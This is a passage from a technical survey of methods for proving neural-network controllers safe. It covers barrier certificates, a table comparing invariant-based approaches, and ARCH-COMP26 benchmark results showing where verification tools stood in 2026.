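The value of $\beta$ starts at or below zero and never rises, so the system can't reach $B$. In continuous time, the last condition becomes $\langle \nabla\beta(x), \dot x\rangle \le 0$, so $\beta$ doesn't increase along the motion.

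The surface $\beta = 0$ can be curved. This helps with the earlier example of rotation without shrinking, where the system starts at $(1,0)$ and the bad states are $|x| \ge 2$. No finite union of polyhedra can prove that system safe, but the function $\beta(x,y) = x^2 + y^2 - 1$ does. It is zero at the start, stays constant as the system rotates, and is at least 3 in every bad state.

A neural controller makes it harder to find $\beta$ and to check the inequality for every state. Zhou and Tripakis cite methods that construct certificates for an existing neural controller and methods that use certificates to train a safe one.

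### Who supplies the invariant, and what does failure mean?

| Approach | What the engineer supplies | What a failed check means | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage test | A template | A later set may still pass | Polyhedra to store, and the network in each optimisation |
| Divided one-step check | The whole invariant | The proposal is wrong, or the pieces are too coarse | Cutting boxes in many dimensions |
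| Embedding system | A first box and its coordinates | The box isn't invariant, or the bounds are loose | Number of faces and looseness of the network bounds |
| Training for invariance | The polytope | Training continues | Number of faces and training rounds |
| Cells | A grid | Some starting cells stay undecided | Number of dimensions, exponentially |
| Predicates | Initial predicates | A real danger, or a need for more predicates | Number of abstract states and calculations with the network |
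| k-induction | A value of $k$ | A larger $k$ may work | Copies of the network |
| Barrier certificate | A family of functions | Another function may work | Checking an inequality over the whole region |

The experiments don't compare these methods on the same systems, but the table suggests when each is useful. If the physics of the plant suggests an invariant with some margin, the one-step check avoids computing hundreds of reach sets. The coverage test is better when the engineer knows which quantities matter but not which combinations of values the controller produces. Grids suit plants with two or three state variables. At 128 cells per dimension, three variables need about 2 million cells, and the eight variables of the two-vehicle example would need about $7 \times 10^{16}$.

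Training can succeed where all the other methods fail, because it changes the system until the system can be proved safe. It does not help an engineer who must verify a controller that is already trained and cannot be changed.

### Where do the tools of 2026 stop?

The main public comparison of closed-loop verifiers is an annual friendly competition. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe its eighth round, in which four tools worked on 12 benchmarks. The tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Every benchmark has a fixed time limit:

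| Benchmark | Time limit | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | Verified by all four tools |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 5 or 20 s | Verified for all three controllers |
| Unicycle model of a car | 10 s | Verified by three tools |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 10 s | Depends on climb rate and pilot's choices |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | Verified by three tools |
| Double pendulum | 0.4 or 1 s | One controller verified, one unsafe |
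| Airplane | 2 s | Unsafe |
| Attitude control | 3 s | Verified by three tools |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | Verified by CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | Unsolved |
| Navigation past an obstacle | 6 s | Verified for both controllers |
| Cart-pole | 10 s | Verified by CORA for a smaller initial set |

Some of these problems would make no sense without a time limit. In the cruise control benchmark, the lead car brakes at about 2 m/s² from 32 m/s, and nothing in the equations makes it stop braking, so it would start to drive backwards after about 16 seconds. The organisers would have to change the model before asking for an unlimited guarantee.

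Even within the time limits, the problems aren't easy. CORA solved the quadrotor problem in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach in almost an hour, though every tool in the comparison by Akinwande and colleagues failed on it. JuliaReach succeeded only after shrinking the initial range of each uncertain variable to a hundredth of its width. Simulations of the docking problem looked stable, but CORA's reach sets grew until they were useless. Sasaki and colleagues report that the lists of verified, falsified and unsolved problems hardly changed from 2025, and that no network had more than a thousand neurons.

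The results also depend on how each tool models the system. Three tools verified the single pendulum with a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. Immrax models the controller as acting continuously, and under that assumption it found that the same network violates the requirement. In the collision avoidance benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations, but the tools followed only one fixed rule for choosing, such as always taking the middle value. A "verified" result there therefore doesn't cover every choice the pilot could make.

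Results on the navigation benchmark support training controllers with verification in mind. The benchmark includes one controller trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and one trained on whole sets of states. CORA verified the ordinary controller in 412 seconds and the set-trained one in 2.3 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the set-trained controller.

Harapanahalli and Coogan also use immrax to bound the plant's motion in their invariance proofs. But immrax's developers can't use the competition to compare unlimited-time guarantees, because none of the benchmarks requires one.

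Outside the competition, CLIPPER and the tutorial by Li and colleagues also prove safety for only finitely many steps. The 2026 papers that claim safety for unlimited time have other restrictions. Kresse and colleagues need a controller with one fixed action per grid cell, and Harapanahalli and Coogan have to train the controller themselves. For the car in a crosswind, Daggitt and colleagues use an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks a proof but relies on a person to supply much of the argument.
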